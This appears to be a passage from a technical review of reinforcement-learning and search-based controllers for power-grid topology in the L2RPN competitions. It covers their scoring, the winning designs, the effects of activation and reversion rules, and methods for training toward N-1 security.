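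In other respects, the score does not reward caution. A controller that completes 12 weeks and does no better than inaction in the other 12 averages 40 points. A controller that blacks out in all 24 weeks, each time after avoiding half the cost difference between inaction and completion, also averages 40, despite causing twice as many blackouts. A week spent at 99% loading earns the same 80 points as a week spent at 70%, apart from the cost of losses, and the state of the grid at the end of the week does not affect the score. Topology actions add no cost, however many the controller takes. The score also values undelivered energy at its market price, which is far below what an outage costs customers.

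No entry earned any of the last 20 points in 2020, so in practice the contest measured survival. The robustness track had 24 weeks, nine of which no entry finished. Marot and colleagues judged two of those nine nearly impossible without load shedding or voltage control, which entrants could not use.

### Spring 2020: valuing the grid just after a switch

The grid had 36 substations, which gave entrants about 65,000 topology actions to choose from. A neural network that has to estimate a separate value for each action learns slowly. *Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (2021) describes how the winning team, from the South Korean university KAIST, avoided this by using afterstates. An afterstate is the state of the grid right after the controller's switching, before demand, weather or faults change it. Different actions can lead to the same afterstate, so the network can use one value for all of them.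 For example, splitting a substation produces the same layout as leaving it alone when it is already split.

The controller chooses an action as follows:

1. If every line is below an activation threshold, it does nothing. A fixed rule reconnects any line that has dropped out.
2. Otherwise, a graph neural network reads the grid. In this kind of network, each point on the grid exchanges information with its neighbours along the lines.
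3. The upper level of the policy proposes a target layout for the substations.
4. The lower level turns the target into a sequence of switching actions, one substation at a time. The order matters, because the grid has to survive at least five minutes in each intermediate layout.

Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the afterstate that action *a* produces from state *s*. Leaving out a bonus for exploration, the value *W* of an afterstate *x* satisfies

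$$W(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^{k} \max_{a'} W(f(s', a'))\,\big]$$

where *s′* is the state at the next decision, *k* steps later. The number *k* varies because the controller may sit idle for hours after a good action. One decision therefore gets credit for the whole quiet period that follows it, which makes learning easier than if the controller had to choose "do nothing" hundreds of times.

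### Autumn 2020: searching a learned shortlist

Baidu's team won both tracks in the autumn with a simpler idea, which Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, describe in detail. They object to the usual practice of penalising forbidden actions in the reward, because a penalty makes such actions rarer without ruling them out. Their controller tests its actions before using them:

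1. Before training, simple expert systems cut the 66,918 topology actions to about 1,000.
2. When a line is close to its limit, the policy network gives each of these actions a probability, and the controller keeps the 100 most probable.
3. It simulates each of the 100 and discards any that break the rules.
4. Of the rest, it takes the one with the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line.

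The last step can be written as

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \in A(s_t)} \ \max_{\ell}\ \rho_\ell\big(f(s_t, a)\big)$$

where *A*(*s_t*) is the shortlist after the check in step 3, ℓ runs over the lines, and *f* is now the simulator's prediction of the next state.

This selection step makes training harder. A small change in the network's weights usually leaves the chosen action the same and occasionally replaces it with another, so ordinary gradient methods have nothing to follow. Zhou and colleagues used evolution strategies instead. They made *n* copies of the policy, added random noise ε_i to the weights θ of each, and ran every copy through whole episodes to get its total reward *R_i*. They then moved the weights towards the copies that did well:

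$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

Here σ is the noise size and α is the step size. The reward was how long the grid survived. Because it measured each copy together with the simulation step, the network learned to propose shortlists from which a short-sighted choice would still work well over a week.

In one scenario, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line that fed the north-east of the grid. Over the next four hours, this controller made 20 changes across seven substations, some in sequences of three to five, and kept the grid running. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. They also think a human could most probably have handled a later attack that defeated the controller.

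In more than 70% of cases, each of the top three controllers changed one substation and then went back to doing nothing. Baidu's controller made 299 substation changes over all the test weeks, and Huawei's second-placed controller made 173. Operators would probably care about that difference, but it did not affect the score.

### 2022: learning from tree search, with redispatch in reserve

The 2021 winners built on Baidu's network and added a sequence of fallbacks. If no single topology action solved the problem, the controller tried several in a row, then redispatch, and finally disconnecting lines. The company enliteAI, which came third in 2021, won in 2022 with a controller modelled on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

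Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, began by finding the 2,000 actions that a brute-force search used most often. During training, the controller explores sequences of these actions as a tree, in which each branch is an action and each node the simulated state that follows. At each node it follows the branch with the highest value of

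$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average result found so far beyond that branch, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the action, *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*, *a*) count earlier visits to the node and the branch, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours actions that have a high *P* and that the search has not yet tried much. The search stops once it has found enough ways back to a safe state, and the controller takes the action whose branch survives longest. The network then trains on these choices, so that later searches reach good actions sooner. As training went on, the controller survived longer while changing fewer substations to relieve each overload, although the reward had no term for changing fewer substations.

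The version with redispatch does not run the full tree search at each step. It uses the trained network like this:

1. If the highest line loading is at most 98%, do nothing or move back towards the reference topology.
2. Otherwise, simulate the best topology action and, separately, the best redispatch. A method called cross-entropy optimisation finds the redispatch by trying many random adjustments, keeping the best and sampling again around them.
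3. If either brings every line below 98%, use it. If both do, use the topology action.
4. If neither does, take the network's five best topology actions, compute a new redispatch to go with each, and choose the pair that leaves the least congestion.

Step 3 favors the action that operators can usually undo sooner, though Dorfer and colleagues chose it to save money. The 98% target leaves very little margin.

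Their comparison of seven controllers, each tested on 520 simulated weeks, is the clearest evidence of what each part contributes:

| Controller | Time survived | Average computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19.2% | 9 ms |
| Network's first choice, untested | 50.4% | 13 ms |
| Simulates every action on the list | 61.1% | 153 ms |
| Simulates the network's top 25 | 65.3% | 34 ms |
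| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 31 ms |
| Full tree search, with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 1,714 ms |
| Network's top 5 plus redispatch | 82.1% | 53 ms |

The combined controller also needed an average of 396 MW of redispatch and curtailment per step, compared with 988 MW for the controller that used only those two actions.

### 2023: learned topology choice with convex optimisation

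Artelys divided the work among several specialised parts. One part determines whether the grid needs any action. If it does, a neural network suggests topology actions. Artelys trained this network to imitate choices collected from a brute-force search, then improved it with PPO.

If no topology action is enough, the controller computes redispatch and curtailment by convex optimisation. In a convex problem, any solution that cannot be improved by a small change is the best one overall, so a solver finds it quickly and reliably. A simplified version is

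$$\min_{\Delta \ge 0} \ \sum_i c_i \Delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i h_i \Delta_i \ge 10$$

for a line that is 10 MW over its limit. Each *i* is a pair of generators, Δ_i the power shifted from one to the other, *c_i* the cost per megawatt and *h_i* the relief on the line per megawatt. Artelys' version also counts carbon emissions. The controller solves the problem for the current topology first and then, if necessary, for the best layouts that the network has suggested.

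The cheapest answer to such a problem can be less conservative than a more expensive one. Suppose the line needs 10 MW of relief. Each megawatt shifted between one pair of generators relieves it by 0.5 MW and costs €30, while each megawatt shifted between another pair relieves it by 0.2 MW and costs €10. The first pair needs a shift of 20 MW, which costs €600. The second needs 50 MW but costs €500, so the solver chooses it. At 4 MW a minute, undoing that shift takes 12.5 minutes instead of five. Designers who wanted smaller changes would have to add a penalty for the size of the shift.

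Finally, a reversion module undoes earlier changes when the grid is calm. It can also restore one zone while another module relieves an overload elsewhere. The controller simulates the result before acting.

This contest was unusual in rewarding more than survival and cost. The published results are consistent with weights of 60% for operation, 15% for avoiding curtailment of renewables and 25% for warning the operator about line failures that the controller could not handle. Artelys scored slightly lower than its nearest rival on operation (61.52 against 61.93) but took first place because its warnings scored higher (61.13 against 48.97).

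### How much of the success came from learning?

Nearly every strong controller simulated its candidate actions before choosing one. In autumn 2020, all the top ten entries in both tracks did this, and Marot and colleagues remark that even the RL teams did not fully trust their networks. The one clear exception, a controller that acted at only two substations, came second in 2019 on the smallest grid. Strong entries also shared hand-written rules: do nothing while no line is near its limit, reconnect lines as soon as possible, and return to the normal layout when it is safe.

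Several teams did well with simulation and rules alone. In the adaptability track of 2020, a controller that worked through an ordered list of 200 actions scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. The teams that came second and third in 2022 used no learning. The second-placed team searched 314 topology actions by brute force and added convex optimisation for redispatch. It had also tried RL, which did no better. The third-placed team listed 1,000 randomly chosen line-switching actions combined with redispatch, and at each step used the one that lowered the highest loading most.

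Learning improved some entries. Baidu's score rose by about 10 points when the team introduced evolution strategies shortly before the deadline. Huawei's team started with a brute-force controller that scored 40 to 45. A network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and RL then raised the network's score to nearly 50. In enliteAI's table, taking the network's first choice without simulating it does worse than simulating every action, but simulating its top 25 choices does better and takes less than a quarter of the time. The network evidently learned something about which actions help later, which a search that simulates only one step ahead cannot measure.

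The usual reply to the success of brute force is that it will not scale. Zhou and colleagues call testing every action unacceptably slow for real grids. At the laptop speed given earlier for a grid of 118 substations, the search times would be roughly:

| Actions considered | One move ahead | Two moves ahead | One move, tested against the loss of each of 186 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 72,957 | 1 minute | 50 days | 3 hours |
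| 2,000 (enliteAI's list) | 1.6 seconds | 55 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 314 (the 2022 runner-up's list) | 0.3 seconds | 1.4 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 25 (a network's shortlist) | 0.02 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 4 seconds |

On a grid of this size, a good list of actions makes brute force fast enough for a decision every five minutes, even with a check for the loss of each line. Learning becomes more useful when a controller has to plan several moves ahead or the grid is much larger. Christian Merz of Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, told the TU Delft session that the need for faster power-flow calculation was one of three main obstacles to moving from L2RPN to a real grid.

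To make a short list, someone first has to find the useful actions, usually by running a very large number of simulations on one particular grid. When the grid changes, both the list and any neural network trained on it may need rebuilding. A shorter list doesn't necessarily make the controller weaker, though. *PowRL* (2022) describes a later RL controller that used far fewer actions than the 2020 winners and matched or beat them on the 2020 test weeks.

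Most of the caution in these controllers comes from outside the learned policy. Serré and colleagues had to limit the size of their baseline's actions because RL controllers tended to change many generators at once and end the game early. With a mid-sized limit and a rule for staying idle, the baseline scored 26.80. Since the controllers make their final choice by simulating candidate actions, designers could make them favour more reversible actions by changing how they rank the candidates, without retraining the network. For example, a controller could pick the action that operators could undo fastest among those that bring every line below 90%.

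## Do rules for acting rarely and restoring the normal layout help?

Nearly every L2RPN controller since 2019 has an activation threshold, most reconnect lines automatically, and about half return to the reference topology in calm periods. A few earn extra reward for staying idle or for keeping near the normal layout. Van der Sar and colleagues collected the usual settings from papers and published code:

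| Rule | Where it works | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold | Outside the policy | Do nothing while every line is below a loading between 0.6 and 1.0 (median 0.95) |
| Automatic reconnection | Outside the policy | Close a disconnected line as soon as the simulator allows it |
| Reversion | Outside the policy | Restore the reference topology while every line is below a loading between 0.8 and 0.95 |
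| Do-nothing bonus | In the reward | 4 points per idle step, in one 2023 entry |
| Distance penalty | In the reward | Less reward the further the layout is from the reference topology, in one 2020 entry |

The activation threshold tends to be higher on larger grids, with a median of 0.98 for 118 substations. Some controllers compare it with the present loading, while others simulate five minutes of inaction and use the predicted loading, which gives one step of warning. Designers sometimes set a lower threshold for training than for operation, because a controller that rarely acts learns slowly. For example, Huawei's 2020 entry trained at 0.9 and ran at 0.999.

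A reversion rule can undo the action that calmed the grid. Suppose splitting a substation lowers a line's loading from 1.02 to 0.88. A rule that reverts below 0.9 would rejoin the substation, the loading would return to 1.02, and the controller would have to split the substation again. Designers therefore often simulate a reversion before making it. EnliteAI also set a minimum time between reversions, and one 2025 controller reverts only between 3 and 6 in the morning, when the grid tends to be more stable.

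### How much does the activation threshold matter?

Van der Sar and colleagues also measured the effects of the three rules outside the policy. They trained PPO controllers on the 14-substation grid, with 133 possible busbar actions, and changed one rule at a time. Each controller trained for 100,000 decisions on 80% of the simulated months. The researchers then compared the controllers on months not used in training, averaging over five training runs per setting. Their standard version had an activation threshold of 0.95 and automatic reconnection, but no reversion.

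Without attacks on lines, a controller that did nothing survived 20.9% of the steps and never completed a month. A greedy search, which simulates every available action and picks the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading, completed every month. The standard PPO controller survived 87% of the steps and completed 78.6% of the months. It took about 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 370 milliseconds for the greedy search.

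Changing the threshold had a larger effect than any other choice they tested. The table gives the share of months completed:

| | Trained at 0.8 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.95 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 0.8 | 13.0% | 10.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Tested at 0.9 | 56.8% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 32.0% |
| Tested at 0.95 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| Tested at 0.99 | 60.6% | 75.6% | 91.6% | 92.6% |

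When controllers were trained and tested with the same loading threshold for acting, the share of months they completed rose from 13.0% at a threshold of 0.8 to 92.6% at 0.99. Much of this gain needs no retraining, since the controllers trained at 0.8 completed 60.6% of the months when tested at 0.99.

One likely reason is that every decision is a chance to make a mistake. If a controller makes a disastrous switch once in 1,000 decisions, it has a 90% chance of getting through 100 decisions without one, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. A low threshold also forces the controller to learn when to leave a healthy grid alone. More training did not solve the problem, because controllers with a threshold of 0.8 soon stopped improving when all the controllers trained for the same amount of time.

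Controllers trained at 0.99 and tested at 0.8 survived 17.8% of the steps, which is worse than doing nothing. They had trained only on grids close to an overload, so they had no experience with the much less heavily loaded grids they faced in testing.

### Can the reward do the same job?

Changing the reward had much less effect. Van der Sar and colleagues compared six reward functions at a threshold of 0.95, and completion ranged from 71.6% to 81.0%. None of the six included a do-nothing bonus or a distance penalty, so these experiments do not show how well either works.

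The do-nothing bonus discourages action even during an overload, whereas an activation threshold discourages it only while the lines are healthy. In the 2023 entry labelled LJN, a step earns 2 − ρ points if the highest line loading, ρ, is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ otherwise. The controller gets 4 more points if it did nothing. Suppose inaction would leave the most loaded line at 1.2, while a switch would bring the highest loading down to 0.8. Inaction earns 3.6 points for that step and the switch earns 1.2. The controller learns to switch only because ignoring the overload may end the episode, along with all later rewards.

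Some evidence counts against the distance penalty. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained AlphaZero-style controllers on a 14-substation grid with an activation threshold of 0.98. The controllers survived an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps when rewarded one point per step survived, but only 4,484 when the reward combined operating costs, overloads, distance from the reference topology and spare line capacity.

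The distance penalty was one of four terms, so it may not be responsible for the drop. But Zetto and colleagues' explanation, that penalties for minor faults can steer the search away from a switch needed to keep the grid running, would apply to it. Marchesini and colleagues also found that their successful controllers tended to rearrange the grid actively, which a penalty for every departure from the normal layout would discourage.

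### What happens when a rule is taken away?

Reversion helped in van der Sar and colleagues' experiments, but only when the controller had trained with it. These are the shares of months completed without attacks:

| | Tested without reversion | Tested with reversion below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reversion | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Trained with reversion below 0.9 | 34.0% | 88.8% |

The 88.8% was the best result of all the combinations tested. Adding the rule to an already trained controller did not help. Removing it from a controller that had trained with it cut completion to less than half the standard level. At these settings, trained controllers used the rule only three or four times a month.

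The policy came to depend on the rule because, during training, the rule was effectively part of the grid. Let *P* be the probabilities of the next state on the grid alone, and *P_g* the probabilities when a rule *g* also makes its own moves. Training with the rule looks for

$$\pi_g = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi; P_g)$$

where *J* is the expected return, as before. This says nothing about *J*(π_g; *P*), the return of the same policy without the rule. For example, a policy could learn to split a substation to relieve this evening's overload and never learn that the split causes trouble tomorrow, because the rule always rejoins the substation overnight.

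Automatic reconnection produced a similar but smaller effect. In tests with line attacks, controllers that had trained with attacks and the rule survived 5.7% of the steps. When tested without the rule, the same controllers survived 2.5%, compared with 3.8% for controllers that had never had it. Without attacks, the rule made little difference because lines rarely disconnected, and trained controllers used it less than once in 200 months.

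These rules will sometimes be unavailable on a real grid. Maintenance on a breaker can block the return to the normal layout, or an operator may turn off automatic reversion. Designers could prepare a controller for this by disabling each rule in some training episodes, and they should at least test it with each rule disabled. A controller could likewise come to depend on a person or safety system that replaces its actions during training.

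### Do the rules help on larger grids and under attack?

Van der Sar and colleagues used one small grid and one algorithm. Marchesini and colleagues tested similar rules with PPO and two other algorithms on four grids. Their idle rule does nothing while every line is below 95%. Their recovery rule uses the same calm periods to restore the reference topology, one substation at a time, starting with the one that differs most from its normal layout. With PPO, the controllers survived the following shares of a month:

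| Grid | No rule | Idle rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, line attacks | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no attacks | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, line attacks and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The idle rule improved survival in all 12 combinations of grid and algorithm. The recovery rule did better than the idle rule on the three larger grids with every algorithm, though sometimes by only one percentage point. It did worse on the smallest grid. The difference may be because a large grid has more substations that a controller can leave split, and because RL has difficulty learning to rejoin them when there are so many possible actions. The rules are still far from sufficient, since the best survival on a larger grid was 29%, or about eight days.

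In van der Sar and colleagues' tests, too, no controller completed a month under line attacks. A controller that did nothing survived 1.9% of the steps, or about half a day, and the greedy search survived 9.0%, or two and a half days. PPO controllers trained with attacks still survived longer with a high threshold, lasting 7.0% of the steps at 0.99 and 1.7% at 0.8. But the researchers suspect that their attacks were too harsh, because the grid becomes almost impossible to run without certain lines.

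*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) reports very different figures from a milder test. The test also used a 14-substation grid, but the opponent could not disconnect the lines the grid could not do without. Instead, it disconnected one of six other lines for four hours, twice a day, and the topology returned to normal every night. An agent that did nothing completed 46.6% of the days, and a greedy search completed 81.8%.

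The shorter episodes account for some of the difference. If a controller has an 81.8% chance of completing each day, and the days are independent, it will complete 28 in a row only about 0.4% of the time. Very different controllers can therefore all score zero on whole months.

### Fewer actions or a wider margin?

Acting rarely does not always make a grid more secure. De Jong and colleagues compared their greedy search with a controller that also simulates the loss of individual lines and chooses the layout that would best withstand it. Both did nothing below a loading of 0.97. Over roughly 28,000 days without attacks, the second controller took 51,716 actions, about twice as many as the greedy search's 25,843. It completed every day, while the greedy search completed 99.7%. When the opponent was active, the second controller completed 92.4% of the days, even though it switched to greedy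 search during each outage.

A high activation threshold also makes the controller act later. Van der Sar and colleagues combined the best settings from their separate experiments in one controller. With a threshold of 0.99, it completed 94.0% of the months and had an overload in 0.013% of the steps, or about one step a month. With 0.95, it completed 96.3% and had an overload in 0.003% of the steps, or about one every four months. The difference in completion may be noise, since removing some of the other supposed improvements raised the score just as much. The drop in overloads is larger and is what one would expect from a controller that acts earlier.

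Grid2Op makes late action look safer than it is, because it tolerates two steps of overload. The N-1 security rule is stricter. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, it limits the transfer to 50 MW, which loads the first line to only 0.67. A controller with a threshold of 0.99 would wait until the transfer reached about 74 MW. If the second line then failed, the first would carry all 74 MW, almost 50% more than its limit. To act in time, the controller would need a threshold of 0.67, well below the 0.8 that gave the worst results in the experiments.

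## How can a controller be trained to survive the loss of any one component?

To check N-1 security, operators keep a contingency list, which names every loss the grid must withstand, and simulate each one. The list normally covers every line, transformer and large generator. Some lists also include a fallen pylon, which can take out several lines at once, or the loss of a whole busbar. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, write the requirement as

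$$\max_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \big|f_e^{(o)}\big| \le \bar f_e \quad \text{for every line } e$$

where 𝒪 is the contingency list, *f_e*^(*o*) is the flow on line *e* after loss *o*, and the right-hand side is the line's limit.

### How one outage loads another line

A shortcut avoids a separate power-flow calculation for every loss. The line outage distribution factor (LODF), written *L*, is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line. If line *k* trips, the flow on line ℓ becomes approximately

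$$f_\ell^{(k)} = f_\ell + L_{\ell k}\, f_k$$

Suppose lines A and B each have a limit of 100 MW, and A carries 80 MW while B carries 60 MW. If A trips, 70% of its flow moves to B, which then carries 60 + 0.7 × 80 = 116 MW. The grid is therefore not N-1 secure, even though it is within its limits before the trip.

The 70% comes from the layout of the grid. Imagine sending 1 MW from one end of A to the other while both lines are in service. If A carries 0.6 MW of it and B carries 0.28 MW, then 0.4 MW avoids A, and B's share of that is 0.28 / 0.4 = 70%. In general,

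$$L_{\ell k} = \frac{h_{\ell k}}{1 - h_{kk}}$$

where *h*_ℓk is the share of power sent between the ends of line *k* that flows over line ℓ. If *k* is the only link between two parts of the grid, *h_kk* is 1 and the formula has no answer, because the power has no other path. The factors rely on the DC approximation, which ignores reactive power, voltage changes and losses.

### Acting before the loss or after it

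Preventive security means that every line stays within its limit after the loss of a component, even if nobody reacts. Corrective security allows a short overload, provided operators have a remedy that works before protection equipment disconnects the line.

In the example, suppose that each megawatt shifted from one generator to another takes 0.5 MW off A and 0.45 MW off B. The preventive solution is to shift 20 MW now, which leaves 70 MW on A and 51 MW on B, so the loss of A would put exactly 100 MW on B. Operators pay for this shift whether or not A fails. The corrective solution is to shift the same 20 MW only if A trips. At 4 MW a minute, this takes five minutes, which is within the time the L2RPN rules allow for an overload. The corrective solution costs nothing on most days, but B will trip too if the generators fail to respond.

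Preventive security leaves operators more choices. After the loss of A, no line is about to trip, so they can start a slow-starting plant, compare several switching options or wait for demand to fall. With corrective security, they can use only remedies that work within minutes and may have no time to reverse a mistaken switching action. Either way, the weakened grid may not withstand a second loss, so operators have to restore N-1 security before one happens.

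### What each training method costs

Designers can build N-1 security into a controller in five main ways. The table shows the estimated extra computing time for each on the grid of 118 substations and 186 lines, at the laptop speed given earlier.

| Method | How it works | Extra computing in training | Extra computing per decision in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Trips lines during training | Little per step, but the controller may need more episodes | None |
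| N-1 term in the reward or a constraint | Penalises the overloads that each loss would cause | 0.15 seconds per step | None |
| N-1 teacher | A slow search finds secure actions for a neural network to imitate | 5 minutes per example, with 2,000 actions to search | None |
| Filtered action set | Removes layouts that the loss of one line could break | Almost none | None |
| Screening | Simulates every loss for each proposed action | None, unless training includes it | 4 seconds for 25 actions |

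An N-1 term would add about four hours to a training run of 100,000 steps. A teacher would need almost a year on one laptop to produce 100,000 examples, although designers can split the work between many computers.

### Training against an opponent

Marot and colleagues report that controllers trained with the opponent from the autumn 2020 competition were more robust and eventually performed better than those from the previous contest, which had no opponent.

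Van der Sar and colleagues found a much worse trade-off with PPO on their 14-substation grid. Under attack, controllers trained against the opponent survived 5.7% of the steps, compared with 4.7% for those trained without it, a gain of about seven hours in a 28-day month. But without attacks, training against the opponent cut the share of months completed from 78.6% to 35.4%.

The opponent may not have caused the whole drop, because the two groups also had different training settings. The controllers that faced the opponent made more passes over each batch of data and received a small bonus for random exploration. Five times as much training did not help them, likely in part because most of their episodes ended within two days, so they rarely trained on the rest of the month. An opponent that started with mild attacks and gradually made them harsher might avoid this problem.

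### Putting possible losses into the reward

An N-1 term gives the controller feedback at every step, even if no line ever trips. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut use this measure in their optimiser, ToOp:

$$\lambda_o = \sum_{e} \max\Big(\max_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \big|f_e^{(o)}\big| - \bar f_e,\; 0\Big)$$

In the example, λ_o is 16 MW if the loss of A is the only contingency. ToOp is not an RL controller, but designers could subtract a multiple of λ_o from an RL controller's reward, so that the controller would gain by removing the risk in advance. One weakness of λ_o is that it uses only the worst loss for each line, so it is the same whether one possible loss would overload B or ten would.

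A constraint can also train a controller to prepare for the loss of a component, if its cost measures the state of the grid after that loss. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller with two safety costs: the share of lines over their limits and the share of busbars outside the permitted voltage range. Both measure the present state of the grid. With 80 MW on A and 60 MW on B, the line cost is zero, so it gives the controller no incentive to prepare for the loss of A.

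Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, do include future outages in a constraint, though only scheduled ones. Their controller uses no learning. When it calculates a redispatch, it applies the LODF formula to each line that will soon go out for maintenance and tries to keep the other lines within their limits afterwards:

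$$\big|\hat f_\ell + L_{\ell k}\, \hat f_k\big| \le \bar f_\ell + \zeta_{\ell k}$$

The hats mark the flows predicted after the redispatch. The extra term ζ allows an overload, with a penalty. Krame Kadurha and colleagues set this penalty below the one for curtailing wind or solar power, so the calculation can accept a predicted overload to avoid curtailment. A designer who wanted a more conservative controller would set the overload penalty above the curtailment penalty.

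### Learning from an N-1 teacher

A teacher can do the expensive calculations before the controller goes into use. De Jong and colleagues used the controller described earlier, which simulates the loss of individual lines, as a teacher. Once a line reaches the activation threshold, it works as follows:

1. It simulates every action and keeps those that leave all lines below their limits.
2. For each of these actions, it simulates the loss of each line on a list and records the highest loading that results.
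3. It takes the action for which this highest loading is lowest.
4. If every remaining action leads to an immediate game over after some loss, or if step 1 left no actions, it ignores possible losses and takes the action with the lowest maximum loading.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \ \max_{k}\ \rho_{\max}(a, k)$$

where ρ_max(*a*, *k*) is the highest line loading after action *a* and the loss of line *k*. The list leaves out the lines that the grid could hardly run without, so the teacher does not enforce the full N-1 requirement.

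De Jong and colleagues then trained a neural network on about 196,000 decisions. Some came from the teacher on the intact grid, and others from a greedy search on grids with one line missing. The network chose the same action as they did in 76% of test cases. The researchers tested it alone and in combination with simulation, on days when an opponent disconnected lines:

| Controller | Days completed | Time per decision |
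|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 81.8% | 0.68 s |
| N-1 teacher | 92.4% | 4.7 s |
| Network alone | 86.3% | 0.0006 s |
| Network, with each action simulated first | 89.6% | 0.01 s |
| The same, with greedy search during overloads | 93.8% | 0.03 s |
| The same, with the N-1 teacher during overloads | 95.2% | 0.09 s |

The best combination completed more days than the teacher and was about 50 times as fast. De Jong and colleagues suspect the network did better because it seldom chose rare actions. The actions the teacher often chose had worked in many situations, so they were probably more robust than actions that suited only a few.

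A teacher can also determine which actions a controller may use. In 2023 Lehna and colleagues added an N-1 teacher to Huawei's 2020 design, which increased the action set from 208 to 508. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the score on the 2020 robustness track rose from 46.89 to 49.12. The new version also returned to the reference topology in calm periods, so the teacher may not account for the whole increase.

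The LJN entry, which van der Sar and colleagues name as the 2023 winner, used three teachers. The first looked for the best action during an overload, and the second for the best action after an attack on a line. The third, an N-1 teacher, looked for actions that would reduce the damage from a possible future attack. Together they produced a list of 1,516 busbar actions. LJN's win shows that a strong controller can be trained with an N-1 teacher, but it doesn't show how much that teacher contributed.

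### Removing fragile layouts

Filtering the action set needs no simulation. The usual N-1 filter permits a split only if each busbar keeps at least two lines, so that losing one line cannot cut off everything else on that busbar. The earlier substation, with four lines, two generators and one load, had 57 usable arrangements. Under the filter, a split must put two lines on each busbar, which can be done in three ways, and each of the other three elements can go on either busbar. This gives 3 × 2³ = 24 split layouts, plus the normal one, so the filter keeps 25 of the 57.

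On van der Sar and colleagues' grid, the filter reduced 133 actions to 73. The table shows how it affected each type of controller:

| Controller | Months completed without attacks: 133 actions | 73 actions | Steps survived under attack: 133 actions | 73 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 100% | 98.0% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| PPO trained without the opponent | 78.6% | 53.6% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
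| PPO trained against the opponent | 35.4% | 16.2% | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The filter therefore helped PPO under attack only if the controller had also trained against the opponent, and the gain was about six hours a month. Without attacks, both PPO versions performed much worse with the filter. Part of that loss may come from the training settings, since the filtered set did better in a further experiment with different settings. The greedy search lost very little, which suggests that the 73 actions were nearly sufficient and that PPO had trouble learning to use them.

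Although it is called an N-1 filter, it checks only connections, not power flows. It would permit a layout in which losing A overloads B, as long as each busbar had two lines. It also does little to shrink a large action set. On the 36-substation grid, it would keep nearly 99% of the actions.

### Screening every action quickly

Screening applies the contingency list to each action before the controller takes it, so it can catch mistakes that training missed. Its main drawback is that it is slow. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster solver that runs LODFs and similar factors for substation splits on graphics processors, calculating billions of power flows per second. At a billion per second, testing every busbar action on the 118-substation grid against the loss of each line would take about 14 milliseconds,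 compared with three hours on the laptop.

The comparison makes the solver look better than it should, because the laptop solves the full power-flow equations while the solver uses the DC approximation, which cannot calculate voltages. ToOp therefore works in two stages. It first makes random changes to the topology and tests tens of thousands of candidates a second with the DC approximation. It then checks some of the best with the full equations. The whole process takes less than 15 minutes. The German operator 50Hertz and the Belgian operator Elia are testing ToOp, according to *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (2026).

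ToOp offers several solutions that differ in how many substations they split, how many lines they disconnect and how many elements they move. Operators can choose a smaller change and accept somewhat more congestion. This choice is useful because, as Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut point out, each additional switch can reduce the need for redispatch but also moves the grid further from the layout that operators understand best. ToOp does not have to remove every N-1 overload, because redispatch follows as a separate step.

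Neural networks can shorten the contingency list. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a graph neural network that predicts which losses will restrict the dispatch, so an optimiser can leave out the rest. A missed contingency could make the result insecure, so a controller using such a network should still check its final choice against the full list. Neural networks can also replace the power-flow calculation. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) reports testing this approach on 100 random line outages in a 118-node grid. Without retraining, the network was less accurate than on the intact grid but still gave reasonable results.

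### Surviving attacks is not the same as N-1 security

A controller can survive most simulated attacks on a grid that is not N-1 secure. Suppose the opponent chooses among ten lines with equal probability, and the loss of one of them would always cause a blackout. The controller survives 90% of single attacks and 59% of weeks with five attacks. It never meets the N-1 requirement, which one fatal loss is enough to break. In symbols, an opponent that attacks line *k* with probability *q_k* trains the controller to maximise

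$$\sum_k q_k\, J_k(\pi)$$

where *J_k* is the expected return when line *k* fails. A high return after common attacks can make up for a blackout after a rare one. Lines that the opponent never attacks do not count at all, and in de Jong and colleagues' tests it attacked only 6 of the 20.

Attacks are in one respect a harder test than an N-1 check, because an attacked line can stay out for hours while demand rises, and an N-1 check usually covers only the moment after the loss.

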